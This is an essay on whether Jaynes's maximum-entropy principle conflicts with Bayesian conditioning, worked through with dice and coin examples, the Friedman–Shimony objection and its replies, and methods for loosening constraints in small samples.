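A summary of the data can't determine what it leaves out, however precise the summary is. Mohammad-Djafari considers a die whose observer reports only some of the counts. Suppose that in 100 throws the first four faces came up 13, 17, 17 and 21 times, and the observer forgot to count the other two separately. Together, those two faces account for 32% of the throws. A uniform prior gives an estimate of 16% each, but maximum likelihood doesn't determine how to divide the 32%. More throws with the same omission would make the total more precise but leave the division just as uncertain.

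An average works in the same way. For the three-sided die that averages 2, it leaves one number undetermined, the frequency $t$ of ones, which equals the frequency of threes. One more average would supply it. The average square is

$$t + 4(1-2t) + 9t = 4 + 2t ,$$

which is 4.5 if half the throws are twos and about 4.67 if the die is fair. If the friend had reported this too, over enough throws, maximum entropy and any prior that doesn't rule out the true frequencies would give the same prediction. For a six-sided die, one average leaves four numbers undetermined, and they have to come from what we know about the die, such as who made it and how.

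## Does maximum entropy contradict Bayesian updating?

Two methods can give different numbers without contradicting each other, since they may start from different assumptions. In "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory" (1971), Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony made the stronger charge that anyone who follows Jaynes's principle at every stage must either break the laws of probability or hold an absurd belief before seeing any data.

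### Friedman and Shimony's argument

Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, restates the argument for a physical system with a list of possible energies. For a die, it runs like this:

1. Someone who knows only which faces are possible gives each face a probability of 1/6.
2. If they then learn that the expectation is $e$, they adopt the maximum-entropy distribution with that expectation, whatever $e$ is.
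3. "The expectation is $e$" is something a person can learn, so it has a probability beforehand, and learning it means conditioning on it.
4. By the law of total probability, their present probability for a face is the average of the probabilities they would have after each possible report, weighted by how probable each report is.

Together these require, for every face $k$,

$$\frac{1}{6} = \sum_e P(e)\, \frac{e^{\lambda_e k}}{Z(\lambda_e)} ,$$

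where $\lambda_e$ is the multiplier that gives an expectation of $e$. Friedman and Shimony showed that this holds only if all the probability is on $e = 3.5$. A person who knows nothing about the die must therefore be certain, before learning anything, that the expectation will turn out to be 3.5. In the physical version, they must be certain that the system's surroundings are infinitely hot, because that is the temperature at which all energies are equally probable.

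The equation fails in a simple example. Suppose someone thinks they will learn that the expectation is either 2 or 5, with equal probability. Maximum entropy assigns a three a probability of 13.6% in the first case and 7.2% in the second, so they should now assign it the average, about 10%. By the same calculation, they should assign 25% to a one and 15% to a two. But the first premise assigns 16.7% to each of these outcomes.

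### The proof

The proof is shortest for a three-sided die. Maximum entropy makes each face $x$ times as probable as the one below it, so the probability of a two is

$$\frac{x}{1 + x + x^2} = \frac{1}{1 + x + 1/x} .$$

The sum $x + 1/x$ is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when $x = 1$. The probability of a two is therefore at most 1/3, and it reaches 1/3 only when the expectation is 2. An average of these probabilities can equal 1/3 only if all the weight is on an expectation of 2.

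Friedman finds this objectionable even apart from the equation, because evidence about the expectation can lower the probability of the middle outcome but can never raise it. If you know this before seeing the evidence, the probability you start with is too high.

The original proof assumed that one outcome equals the mean of all of them, as the two does here. An ordinary die has no face with 3.5 spots, so Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, gives a proof that doesn't need the assumption. Write $g(k)$ for the right side of the equation above, and let $k$ vary continuously. Differentiating twice gives

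$$g''(k) = \sum_e P(e)\, \lambda_e^2\, \frac{e^{\lambda_e k}}{Z(\lambda_e)} .$$

This is positive unless $\lambda_e = 0$ is certain. If it is positive, the graph of $g$ bends upwards everywhere, so it can meet any horizontal line at most twice. But $g$ has to equal 1/6 at six different faces, so $\lambda_e = 0$ must be certain.

The proof needs at least three outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a coin. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a coin's expectation is the probability of heads. Someone who thinks that probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80% can consistently give heads 50% now. Examples with coins can therefore make the method look safer than it is.

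Near-certainty is enough for approximate agreement, which is why the Bayesian model closest to maximum entropy, the one with the multinomial prior, needs a large $L$. A large $L$ makes nearly all dice average close to 3.5.

### Is it reasonable to be certain?

The first defenders tried to show that the certainty was harmless. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, point out that "the expected value is the middle value" and "I have no reason to choose one value over another" lead to the same distribution, and conclude that the two statements "say the same thing".

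Friedman replies that this assumes the principle under dispute. The first statement should mean that we have enough information to fix the expectation at 3.5, and the second that we have no information beyond the list of outcomes. Someone who had seen two million throws average 3.5 would be in roughly the first position, and someone who had never seen the die would be in the second. Both might give each face 1/6 on the next throw. But if the next fifty throws averaged 5, the second person should start to suspect the die, while the first should hardly change their mind.

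David Gage and David Hestenes offered another defence in 1973. They noted that the expectation under the even distribution is 3.5, so the background information does imply a definite value. Friedman accepts this but denies that it makes the later expectation certain. Someone who hasn't looked at a coin that has either two heads or two tails gives it a 50% chance of landing heads, but knows that looking will change this to 0% or 100%. If a present expectation were also a certain prediction of the later one, no evidence could ever change it, and nobody could justify resetting it to match a different measured average.

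Arthur Hobson accepted the conclusion. According to Shimony, Hobson applied maximum entropy to whole sequences of throws, which makes the throws independent and a long-run average of 3.5 certain. Hobson thought this reasonable for someone told only that the die is a cube with the usual spots. A prediction can be certain given the available information and still be wrong if that information leaves out something important.

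Shimony answers by considering the die's centre of mass, which must be somewhere inside the die. Moving it towards one face makes the opposite face more likely to land on top. Someone certain that the long-run average is 3.5 must therefore give zero probability to almost every position, leaving only those that keep the average at 3.5. Someone who knows nothing about how the die was made needn't think all positions equally probable, but has no grounds for ruling out most of the die's volume. Shimony thinks that Jaynes, who insisted on acknowledging ignorance, should agree.

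This reply seems right to me for dice, but Hobson could still limit his argument to throws we know nothing about, not even that they involve the same object.

Shimony considers that case too, and answers that a lack of information about a link between the throws does not rule one out. Of the inductive rules that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied, only one makes the throws independent in this way, and Carnap had rejected it. A commenter on *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* notes that Jaynes, in his own textbook, calls someone who reasons like this the "poorly informed robot".

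### Seidenfeld's extensions

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised the objection in a 1979 critique of objective Bayesianism and again in "Entropy and Uncertainty" (1986). The later paper begins with a case where the two methods agree. If the starting distribution is uniform and the constraint makes some event certain, maximising entropy gives the same result as conditioning on that event. For example, if we learn that a die landed on a four, five or six, both methods give each of those faces a probability of 1/3.

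The agreement does not extend to expectations in general. Seidenfeld proved that no exchangeable model yields the predictions of Jaynes's die problem when the constraint comes from the usual constraint rule. (The five-then-six example, in which a five had to be impossible from the start, is a simple instance.)

Minimising relative entropy instead does not remove the difficulty. Suppose we learn only that a six is three times as probable as a five. Starting from equal probabilities, the distribution with the smallest relative entropy gives a six 22.9% and a five 7.6%. The other four faces rise from a combined 66.7% to 69.5%, although we learned nothing about them. They would rise for any ratio other than one to one. Someone who expects to learn the ratio, and isn't certain it will be one to one, should therefore already have given those four faces more than 66.7%. Bas van Fraassen had published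 a similar puzzle in 1981.

Seidenfeld also showed that the answer can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. For the three-sided die that averages 2.5, maximum entropy gives (0.116, 0.268, 0.616). If a three can come up in red or blue, and we maximise entropy over the four outcomes with the same average, the probabilities of one, two and three become (0.143, 0.214, 0.643). We can prevent this by using relative entropy with a reference that gives each colour of three a probability of 1/6, but then we need a reason to choose that reference, and a Bayesian who wants an even prior has the same problem.

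### Jaynes's reply

Jaynes rejected the third premise. In the space of possible throws, an event is a set of outcomes, such as "the die shows an even number". "The expectation is 5" describes a probability distribution, and any face can come up whether or not it is true. It is therefore not an event in the original space and has no probability there, so the law of total probability can't be used to average over possible expectations. On this view, we use maximum entropy to choose a distribution and Bayes' theorem to calculate probabilities within it.

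The reply is convincing when the expectation is simply stipulated. A textbook exercise that begins "let the expectation be 5" gives no information about how probable that stipulation was. The reply is less convincing when the expectation comes from a source such as a maker's certificate. The certificate might have stated 4 or 5 or nothing at all, and before opening the box a buyer can ask how probable each of these is. A certificate stating 5 is then an event in a larger space, and once the buyer assigns it a probability, Friedman and Shimony's equation applies again.

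Caticha instead denies that the first two premises describe the same person. Someone who would use the exponential family for every possible expectation already knows something about the die, so they shouldn't start with equal probabilities.

This restores consistency, but the starting distribution may look odd. If beliefs about $\lambda$ form a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, a one and a six each have a probability of 21.3% before any throws, while a three and a four each have 13.2%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, every face is within 0.3 percentage points of 1/6. Someone who thinks that dice are nearly fair therefore starts with a nearly uniform distribution, but also gives two throws very little weight.

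### When the constraint comes from a sample average

Jaynes's reply fails in the case where people most often use the constraint rule. "Two throws averaged 5" is an event made up of three of the 36 possible pairs, and it has a probability under any model of the throws.

We can therefore check the rule directly. The table shows the probability that the third throw is a three or a four after each possible report about the first two. The probabilities of the reports come from the flat prior over long-run frequencies.

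| Average of two throws | Probability of this report | Constraint rule | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 14.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 or 4 | 28.6% | 32.0% | 37.5% |
| 2.5 or 4.5 | 19.0% | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| 2 or 5 | 19.0% | 20.8% | 31.3% |
| 1.5 or 5.5 | 9.5% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| 1 or 6 | 9.5% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Weighted average | | 24.2% | 33.3% |

Before any throws, both methods give a 33.3% probability of a three or a four. Under Bayes' theorem, some reports raise this figure and others lower it, and the changes cancel out on average. Under the constraint rule, no report can raise it. A different prior would change the weights in the second column, but the rule's average would still be below 33.3% unless two throws were certain to average 3.5. No exchangeable model can make that certain, because any two of the three throws would then have to total seven, and every throw would have to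 show 3.5, which is impossible.

The inconsistency can cost money. For example, someone who uses the constraint rule regards 33.3p as a fair price, before the first throw, for a ticket that pays £1 if the third throw is a three or a four. If the first two throws average 5, they regard 20.8p as fair and will sell the ticket back at that price. A trader who sells them the ticket before the first throw and buys it back after the second never loses on the two trades, and makes a profit unless the average is exactly 3.5. With a fair die, the trader profits five times in six.

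The constraint rule is for learning from records, and its user can work out in advance what it will require after each one. This counts against a possible defence, that the user never promised to treat the record as evidence about the same die they had in mind at the start.

### Maximum entropy as a kind of conditioning

Another response is to find a larger space in which maximum entropy does amount to conditioning. The philosopher Brian Skyrms took this approach in *Maximum entropy inference as a special case of conditionalization* (1985). We consider a very long series of throws instead of one, and read the constraint as a statement about their average. That statement is an event in the larger space, so we can condition on it. If every sequence was equally probable beforehand, the conditional limit theorem gives the maximum-entropy probabilities for any one throw in the series.

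Friedman and Shimony's conclusion still holds here, but it is harmless. When all sequences are equally probable, a very long series is practically certain to average 3.5, which is the certainty they said the method requires.

This interpretation requires the throws to be independent with known probabilities, the series to be long, and the throw in question to belong to it. The third throw does not meet the last condition, because it is not one of the two that averaged 5. Reading the constraint as an average over a series that includes it would mean inventing a series that nobody observed. Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, object to such inventions and prefer to use an expectation as given, without "additional assumptions about an imagined reality".

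### Bayes' rule as a case of minimising relative entropy

The opposite claim is that Bayesian updating is a special case of the entropy method. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, credit the result to P. M. Williams, who published it in 1980. They distinguish Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, from Bayes' rule, the policy of adopting the conditional probability as one's new belief once the data arrive. One can accept the theorem and still ask for a reason to follow the rule.

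Giffin and Caticha's derivation considers the data and the unknown parameter together. Let $x$ be the possible data and $q$ the long-run frequencies. Before the observation, beliefs about both are

$$P_{\text{old}}(x, q) = p(q)\, P(x \mid q) .$$

Now we observe a particular record, $x^*$. The new distribution $P$ must make it certain, so the total probability of $x^*$ is 1 and that of every other record is 0. This is one constraint for each possible record, with its own multiplier $\lambda(x)$. Among the distributions that satisfy them all, we look for the one with the smallest relative entropy to $P_{\text{old}}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

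$$P_{\text{new}}(x, q) = P_{\text{old}}(x, q)\, \frac{e^{\lambda(x)}}{z} ,$$

where $z$ makes the total equal 1. The factor on the right depends on $x$ but not on $q$. For any given record, it therefore scales all values of $q$ equally and leaves their relative probabilities as they were. The constraints fix its size, which must be $1/P_{\text{old}}(x^*)$ for the observed record and zero for the rest. Adding up over $x$, we get

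$$P_{\text{new}}(q) = \frac{p(q)\,P(x^* \mid q)}{P_{\text{old}}(x^*)} ,$$

which is the Bayesian posterior.

In the coin example, the coin is either fair or biased 90% towards heads. Before two tosses, "fair, and both heads" has a probability of 0.125, and "biased, and both heads" has a probability of 0.405. If both tosses are heads, the constraint removes every other record. Dividing 0.405 by the sum of the two probabilities, 0.53, gives the biased coin a probability of 0.76, the same as Bayes' theorem gave.

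The same method covers uncertain observations. Suppose you glimpse a single toss in poor light and end up 80% sure that it was heads. The constraint then sets the probability of heads to 0.8 and of tails to 0.2. The probability that the coin is biased is 0.643 after heads and 0.167 after tails, so the new probability is 0.8 × 0.643 + 0.2 × 0.167, or about 0.55. Philosophers call this Jeffrey's rule, and Caticha and Giffin derive it as another special case of the method.

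Later work also places maximum entropy and Bayesian updating in a single framework. *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (Toda, 2011) derives minimum relative entropy, Bayes' rule and maximum likelihood from a modified version of Jaynes's axioms. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (Caticha, 2021) presents maximum entropy and Bayes' rule as special cases of one updating method.

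None of this supports the constraint rule. In the derivation, the only constraint is that the observed record occurred, which places no condition on the expectation of a later throw. Suppose we start with the flat prior and learn that two throws averaged 5. We give all the probability to the pairs with that average and keep everything else as close as possible to what it was. The expectation for the third throw is then 3.875. To get 5, we would have to add a second constraint that is not in the report.

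The derivation also does not refute Friedman and Shimony's result. It shows that minimising relative entropy respects the law of total probability when the constraints make a record certain, but it does not cover constraints that fix an expectation.

### Two problems about a die factory

Giffin and Caticha use two problems to show how the kinds of information differ. A factory makes loaded dice, and no two are loaded alike. We know only that, averaged over the factory's dice, a two is twice as probable as a five. This is a constraint on expectations, $\langle q_2 \rangle = 2\langle q_5 \rangle$, where $q_i$ is a die's probability of landing on $i$ and the brackets mean an average over what we believe about $q$.

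In the first problem, a customer buys one die and throws it many times. The factory's average was useful before the first throw, but it describes the factory and not this die. The customer should therefore process the information in sequence, first using the constraint to form a prior and then using Bayes' rule for the throws. The result is

$$P(q) \propto p(q)\; e^{\lambda (q_2 - 2q_5)}\; P(x^* \mid q) ,$$

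with $\lambda$ chosen so that the prior satisfies the constraint. The posterior need not satisfy it. If the die keeps showing fives, the customer will rightly conclude that it is unlike the average die.

In the second problem, a quality-control engineer wants to know about the factory's whole output. The engineer throws dice chosen at random and still regards the two-to-one average as correct. The throws now add to the earlier information instead of replacing it, so both constraints must hold at the end. The formula has the same form, but the multiplier takes a different value so that the posterior satisfies the constraint.

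A version with coins shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a mint's coins land heads 60% of the time on average, and our prior over a coin's long-run frequency of heads is otherwise flat. Imposing the 60% average as a constraint turns the flat prior into one proportional to $e^{1.23q}$, where $q$ is that frequency. If one coin then lands heads in 3 of 10 tosses, its expected frequency of heads falls to 35.5%, compared with 33.3% without the information about the mint. If we instead insist that the 60% average still holds after the tosses, the expected frequency is 60% whatever the results.

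Order matters for the same reason. Data constraints can be imposed in any order, because each toss is a separate variable and a later result can't undo an earlier one. But new data can move an expectation away from the value an earlier constraint gave it. Using the mint's average first and the tosses second gives 35.5%. Reversing the order gives 60%, the same as imposing both together, because adjusting the expectation afterwards leaves the observed record certain. Critics have called this dependence on order a defect. Giffin and Caticha reply that the two orders represent different information, and that the user has to decide whether the old constraint is still valid.

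Giffin and Caticha also claim that Bayes' rule cannot handle the engineer's problem. This is doubtful. A Bayesian can put a prior over the possible populations of dice, give zero probability to any population without the two-to-one average, and then condition on the throws. Every remaining population has the right average, so no amount of data can violate the constraint. They warn against imaginary ensembles, but a factory's output is a real collection of dice.

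In the running example, the two throws are like the customer's throws, but the constraint rule treats their average like the factory's figure, as a condition that the updated beliefs must satisfy.

### The choice of constraint rule

Uffink concluded that whether maximum entropy and Bayesian conditioning conflict depends crucially on the choice of constraint rule. The results above support this. Minimising relative entropy is the same as conditioning if the rule makes the observed record certain. But if the rule sets the expected value of the next roll equal to the sample average, the two methods conflict whenever that average could be something other than 3.5.

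Friedman considered a more cautious rule that requires the expectation only to lie within some interval, since no finite amount of evidence can fix it exactly. Maximum entropy then gives the even distribution if the interval contains 3.5, and otherwise gives a distribution whose expectation is the end of the interval nearest to 3.5. This rule is still inconsistent with the equal starting probabilities unless the interval is certain to contain 3.5, in which case the evidence never changes the prediction.

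A rule can also reduce the conflict without removing it. Suppose that after two throws we set the expectation to the value the flat prior gives, which is 3.875 for an average of 5, and then maximise entropy. The weighted average in the table's third column rises from 24.2% to 32.8%, half a percentage point below the required 33.3%. By Shimony's proof, it can't reach 33.3% as long as we constrain only the expected number of spots and some reports change that expectation. To close the gap, we would have to constrain the probability of every face, and we would need the Bayesian prediction to get those probabilities.

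## How can the rule be corrected for small samples?

If a coin lands heads on both of two tosses, the constraint rule gives heads a probability of 1 on the third, while Laplace's rule of succession gives it 3/4. Several corrections lower the constraint rule's probability, but each requires the user to choose something that can't be determined from two tosses.

### Loosening the constraint

Count heads as 1 and tails as 0. The sample average is then 1, and the expectation for the next toss is the probability of heads, $p$. Instead of requiring $p = 1$, we can require only that $p$ lie within some distance β of 1. A coin's entropy rises as $p$ moves towards 1/2, so maximising it takes us as far in that direction as the constraint allows:

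$$p = \max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \beta\right) .$$

Setting β to 1/4 gives Laplace's answer. If β is 1/2 or more, the tosses have no effect on the prediction. For a die, the expectation moves β spots from the sample average towards 3.5, but not past it.

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, point out that a sample average almost never equals the true expectation, so the true distribution itself usually breaks the constraint rule. They choose β so that the truth probably satisfies the looser constraint. For $c$ quantities, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, one of their formulas is

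$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2c/\delta)}{2N}} ,$$

where δ is the chance we accept that any of the $c$ averages is off by more than β.

The table shows what several choices of β predict after an unbroken run of heads:

| Choice of β | 2 heads | 10 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (the constraint rule) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always 1/4 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One standard error for a fair coin, 0.5/√N | 65% | 84% | 95% |
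| Dudík and colleagues' formula, δ = 5% | 50% | 57% | 86% |
| 1/(N + 2), which matches Laplace | 75% | 92% | 99% |

A constant β keeps the data from dominating the prediction, however large the sample size $N$. The error of a sample average typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a β meant to cover that error should shrink at the same rate. Laplace's rule corresponds to a β that shrinks faster, like $1/N$.

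With δ = 5%, the formula is very cautious when there is only one quantity. A coin must land heads eight times in a row before the prediction moves at all, and then it moves only to 52%. If a die's throws average 5, the prediction doesn't change until the 21st throw, although a fair die has only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of averaging 5 or more over 20 throws.

### The equivalent prior

Loosening the constraint has the same effect as penalising large values of λ. The loosened problem leads to the λ that minimises

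$$\ln Z(\lambda) - \lambda F + \beta|\lambda| ,$$

where $F$ is the sample average. Without the last term, this is the average logarithmic penalty on the data, and its minimum is the maximum-likelihood fit. With it, setting the derivative to zero for a positive λ gives

$$\sum_i p_i f_i = F - \beta ,$$

which is the end of the permitted interval.

Dudík and colleagues also interpret minimising this sum in Bayesian terms, as finding the most probable λ under a prior proportional to $e^{-N\beta|\lambda|}$. Statisticians call this a Laplace prior, though it is not the flat prior behind Laplace's rule. If we penalise the square of λ instead, the equivalent prior is a bell curve, like the one used to correct Jaynes's argument from likelihood.

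The equivalent prior has $N$ in its exponent, so if β is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, the prior gets narrower as the data accumulate. It therefore can't describe what anyone believed beforehand. A fixed prior requires β to shrink like $1/N$. For example, a β of 1/4 after two tosses corresponds to the prior $e^{-|\lambda|/2}$. Keeping that prior gives heads a probability of 50% after one head, 75% after two in a row and 95% after ten. The first head has no effect because the prior has a sharp corner at λ = 0. A bell-curve prior has no corner, so even one toss changes the prediction.

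### What the loosened constraint guarantees

A β that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ is poor Bayesianism, but it comes with a guarantee that needs no prior. Write $\ell(\lambda)$ for the average logarithmic penalty on new observations and $\ell_N(\lambda)$ for the average on the data. The two differ by λ times the error in the sample average. If that error is at most β, they differ by at most $\beta|\lambda|$. Let $\hat\lambda$ be the fitted value and $\lambda^*$ any other value. Then

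$$\ell(\hat\lambda) \;\le\; \ell_N(\hat\lambda) + \beta|\hat\lambda| \;\le\; \ell_N(\lambda^*) + \beta|\lambda^*| \;\le\; \ell(\lambda^*) + 2\beta|\lambda^*| .$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $\hat\lambda$ minimises the penalised sum. So if $N$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the loosened method predicts almost as well as the best member of the exponential family.

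For one die, the sample must be large before the bound is useful. If the die is loaded exactly as maximum entropy predicts for an average of 5, the bound guarantees less than the even distribution already achieves until there have been about 400 throws. The guarantee is more impressive when there are many constraints, because β grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from one constraint to 5,050 multiplies β by just 1.8.

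Neither the guarantee nor the tolerance helps if the family is wrong. A recent method by Nghiem and Maréchal relaxes targets that are noisy or inconsistent. As *Matched generating elements in maximum entropy density reconstruction* (2026) notes, this changes how closely a model must match the chosen quantities, but not which quantities they are.

### Where will the next bird be?

Dudík and colleagues tested loosened constraints using sightings of four bird species, each recorded at between 198 and 1,850 locations. They divided North America into a grid with 58,065 usable cells and treated each sighting as a draw from an unknown distribution over the cells. The constraints came from seven environmental variables, such as elevation, rainfall and average temperature. For each species, they fitted the model to half of the locations, measured the logarithmic penalty on the other half, and averaged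 the results over ten random splits.

Some of their models constrained only averages, squares and products of the variables. Others constrained the share of sightings above a threshold, such as a certain elevation, with up to 58,064 thresholds per variable. With so many constraints and no tolerance, the model would put all its probability on environmental values that had appeared in the sample.

Here they set β for each quantity to a constant, β₀, times the sample standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{N}$. With threshold constraints, a β₀ of about 1 worked best for all four species, especially in larger samples. At 0.01, the model had sharp peaks at single sightings, and at 1 those peaks disappeared. For the simpler constraints, the best value varied with the species and the sample size, and loosening the constraints mattered less as the number of sightings grew. When there were few sightings,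 a β₀ of 0.1 was too small for two of the species, and the simpler models overfitted badly.

This version of β fails on the coin because two heads have a sample standard deviation of zero, so β is zero and heads is certain again. It also treats two dice records with the same average very differently. With β₀ = 1, a four and a six lead to an expectation of 4, while two fives lead to an expectation of 5. Dudík and colleagues recommend, based on their theory, a slightly larger variance than the one in the sample, which avoids the zero. After two heads, the variance would come entirely from the added amount.

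Anyone who loosens the constraint therefore has to choose β, or the δ or β₀ that determines it. If β is too small, the model fits accidents of the sample, and if β is too large, the model leaves out real evidence. With plenty of data, one can test several values on observations held back from the fit, as these experiments did, but two tosses are too few for that.

Small errors in a constraint do much less harm. For quantum systems, *Stability of Maximum-Entropy Inference in Finite Dimensions* (2025) derives limits on how far a state can be from the maximum-entropy state if it nearly matches the required expectations and entropy. Similarly, for the die, an error of 0.01 spots in an average near 5 changes the probability of a six by only about 0.3 percentage points. But after two throws, the typical error in the average is over a hundred times larger than that 0.01.

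### Confidence intervals

Each choice of β gives a different constraint rule, and Uffink investigated several alternatives to the usual one. Another candidate is the confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true value in at least 95% of samples. For two heads in two tosses, the standard exact 95% interval for the coin's long-run frequency of heads runs from 15.8% to 100%.

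Intervals fit naturally into the philosopher Jon Williamson's objective Bayesianism. Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, requires degrees of belief to fit the evidence first, and then to be as even as the evidence permits. If you know only that it rains after 70% to 80% of days like today, your degree of belief that it will rain tomorrow should be 0.7, because that is the value in the range closest to 1/2.

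If we treat the coin's confidence interval in the same way, the prediction after two heads is 50% at every confidence level from 50% upwards, because the interval includes 1/2. Even after 60 heads in 100 tosses, the prediction at the 95% level is still 50%, because the interval runs from 49.7% to 69.7%.

Williamson anticipates part of this problem in a footnote. He notes that if 70% to 80% were a confidence interval, 75% would be the most plausible value, and arguably you should believe in rain to degree 0.75. The midpoint of the interval for two heads is 57.9%, which is more reasonable than 50%. But in large samples a confidence interval is nearly symmetrical around the sample average, so its midpoint is close to the constraint rule's answer. That does little harm, since for 60 heads in 100 tosses the midpoint is 59.7% and Laplace's rule gives 59.8%.

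In *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian* (2015), George Masterton proposes spreading belief evenly over the possible chances instead of choosing the most even prediction. *Invariant Equivocation* shows that this is equivalent to taking the centre of mass of the permitted distributions. If the permitted chances form an interval, the prediction is again the midpoint, whether or not the interval is a confidence interval.

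Williamson (2022), in *Bayesianism from a philosophical perspective and its application to medicine*, limits direct calibration to datasets that are "large enough" for the user to accept their frequencies as estimates. Maximum entropy then fills in the connections between variables that no single dataset covers. In his example, Nagl and colleagues combined records of 4,731 breast cancer patients with genetic datasets of 502 and 119 cases. A frequency estimated from 119 cases has a standard error of up to 4.6 percentage points, so someone still had to decide that this was accurate enough.

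Williamson also argues that calibration can conflict with Bayes' theorem. Suppose some faces of a die are red, and red has a long-run frequency of 2/3. We give the next throw a probability of 2/3 of being red and 1/3 of being a five or a six. Then we learn that the red faces are the five and the six. Both probabilities should now be 2/3, but conditioning on "the next throw is red if and only if it is a five or a six" makes them both 1/2.

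A Bayesian can reply that we also learned from the positions of the red faces that fives and sixes together have a long-run frequency of 2/3, and that conditioning on this gives 2/3 for the next throw. In any case, the example assumes that we know the frequency. After two tosses of a coin we don't, and a rule for following known frequencies doesn't determine how closely to follow the sample.

### Averaging over the unknown expectation

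A second approach keeps the exact constraint but admits that we don't know its value. Fernandez-de-Cossio and Fernandez-de-Cossio Diaz take the maximum-entropy distribution for each possible expectation $M$, and weight these distributions by how probable each $M$ is given the data:

$$P(\text{next} = k \mid D) = \int P(k \mid M)\; P(M \mid D)\, dM .$$

For a coin, a flat prior on $M$ leads to Laplace's rule. In a comparison covering samples of up to 100 tosses, Laplace's rule and the constraint rule agree when half the tosses are heads and differ most when all are heads.

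The flat prior on λ in their general theory, which recovers the constraint rule for a die, doesn't work after two heads. The probability of the data stays close to 1 however large λ becomes, so the posterior has no finite total. If we restrict λ to between −10 and 10, the probability of a third head is 94%, and between −100 and 100 it is 99.5%.

For two throws of a die that averaged 5, the flat prior on λ gives a finite answer, but "flat" can mean at least three things:

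| What the prior treats as equally probable | Expectation of the third throw | Probability of a six |
|---|---|---|
| All values of λ | 5.00 | 54% |
| All expectations from 1 to 6 | 4.50 | 39% |
| All sets of long-run frequencies | 3.875 | 19% |

The first two rows assume that the die's distribution belongs to the exponential family, and the third uses the Dirichlet prior with α = 1. Averaging over λ gives a six an even higher probability than the constraint rule's 47.8%.

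Fernandez-de-Cossio and Fernandez-de-Cossio Diaz plot how belief about a die's expectation narrows between 1 and 10,000 throws. They note that even after 30 ones in a row, a little probability remains for expectations above 1. Their printed formula for the die leaves out the exponent $N$ that their general formula puts on $1/Z$, and without it the posterior for two throws averaging 5 has no finite total. Restoring the exponent fixes that case, but the posterior after 30 ones still has no finite total, for the same reason as after two heads. A flat prior on the expectation would make the total finite in both cases.

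Their last example is an Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. Each unit points up or down, and neighbouring units tend to agree or disagree. They drew ten configurations from a small model with known parameters and tried to recover the parameters by matching averages. The estimates were very close to the true parameters when they matched the model's true expectations, but markedly different when they matched the averages of the ten configurations, even after 10,000 rounds of fitting.

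This shows that the error comes from the sample, not the computation. It doesn't test the correction, because someone with only ten configurations wouldn't know the true expectations. A second example, with 500 configurations, comes closer to a test. The most probable value of one parameter differed from the true value, but the true value was well within the range that the posterior supported.

Cheeseman and Stutz make a related proposal, which is to describe what we know about the expectation with a bell curve that gets narrower as the sample grows, and work out the resulting uncertainty in each maximum-entropy probability. Jaynes had mentioned something similar and dismissed it as ad hoc. He preferred to add a constraint on the variance of the uncertain value. Cheeseman and Stutz object that this constraint describes our uncertainty about the expectation, whereas the entropy calculation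 can only use constraints on the probabilities of the outcomes.

Their method gives realistic error bars, but it doesn't necessarily correct the prediction. The mean of a bell curve centred on the sample average is that same average, so the expected value of the next observation doesn't change. It changes only if a limit cuts off part of the curve, as happens after two heads in two tosses, because no probability can exceed 1. If we use a fair coin's standard error for the width and cut the curve off at 0 and 1, the probability of a third head is 72%. Cheeseman and Stutz also warn that the method assumes the set of constraints is complete, and that we have no good reason to believe the predictions unless we have good reason to believe this assumption.

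So the user of these methods has to choose a prior or a density for the expectation. A bad choice can leave the original problem in place, as the flat prior on λ does, while appearing to solve it.

### Using entropy only for the prior

Foley and Scharfenaker use entropy earlier in the calculation, in their prior over the long-run frequencies $q$. With observed frequencies $f$ and no other information, the posterior is

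$$P(q \mid f) \;\propto\; e^{H(q)}\; e^{-N D(f\|q)} .$$

After two heads, this gives a third head a probability of 72%, slightly below Laplace's 75% because the prior mildly favours a fair coin. We choose how strong that preference is. If we multiply the entropy by 50, as in the entropic priors discussed earlier, the probability falls to 52%.

Constraints act on the prior too. An exact constraint gives zero probability to every $q$ that violates it. An approximate one only lowers the probability of a violation, and a tolerance determines how sharply. Suppose a mint certifies that a coin lands heads half the time. If we treat this as exact, the prediction stays at 50% whatever the coin does. If we multiply the entropy prior by a bell curve around 1/2, the result depends on the curve's standard deviation:

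| Tolerance | After 2 heads | After 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 50% | 50% |
| 5 percentage points | 51% | 59% |
| 20 percentage points | 61% | 92% |

If the coin turns out to have two heads, someone who trusted the mint to within 5 points has barely noticed after 20 tosses.

The bell curve in this example differs slightly from Foley and Scharfenaker's formula. They limit the average squared distance between the outcomes and a model's prediction, which makes sense for points scattered around a straight line but less sense for a coin. If the mint certifies 60% heads, a head (1) is closer to 0.6 than a tail (0) is, so their penalty is smallest for a coin that always lands heads.

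When the tolerance is unknown, they give it a prior of its own and estimate it along with everything else. Their main example is the profit rates of firms. In theory, capital moves from industries with low profits to those with high ones, which keeps profit rates from drifting far apart. The theory doesn't specify how strong this effect is, so they infer its strength from firms' balance sheets. To simplify the calculation, they assume that competition has already brought the system close to a statistical equilibrium. Without that assumption, one has to average over all the possible distributions.

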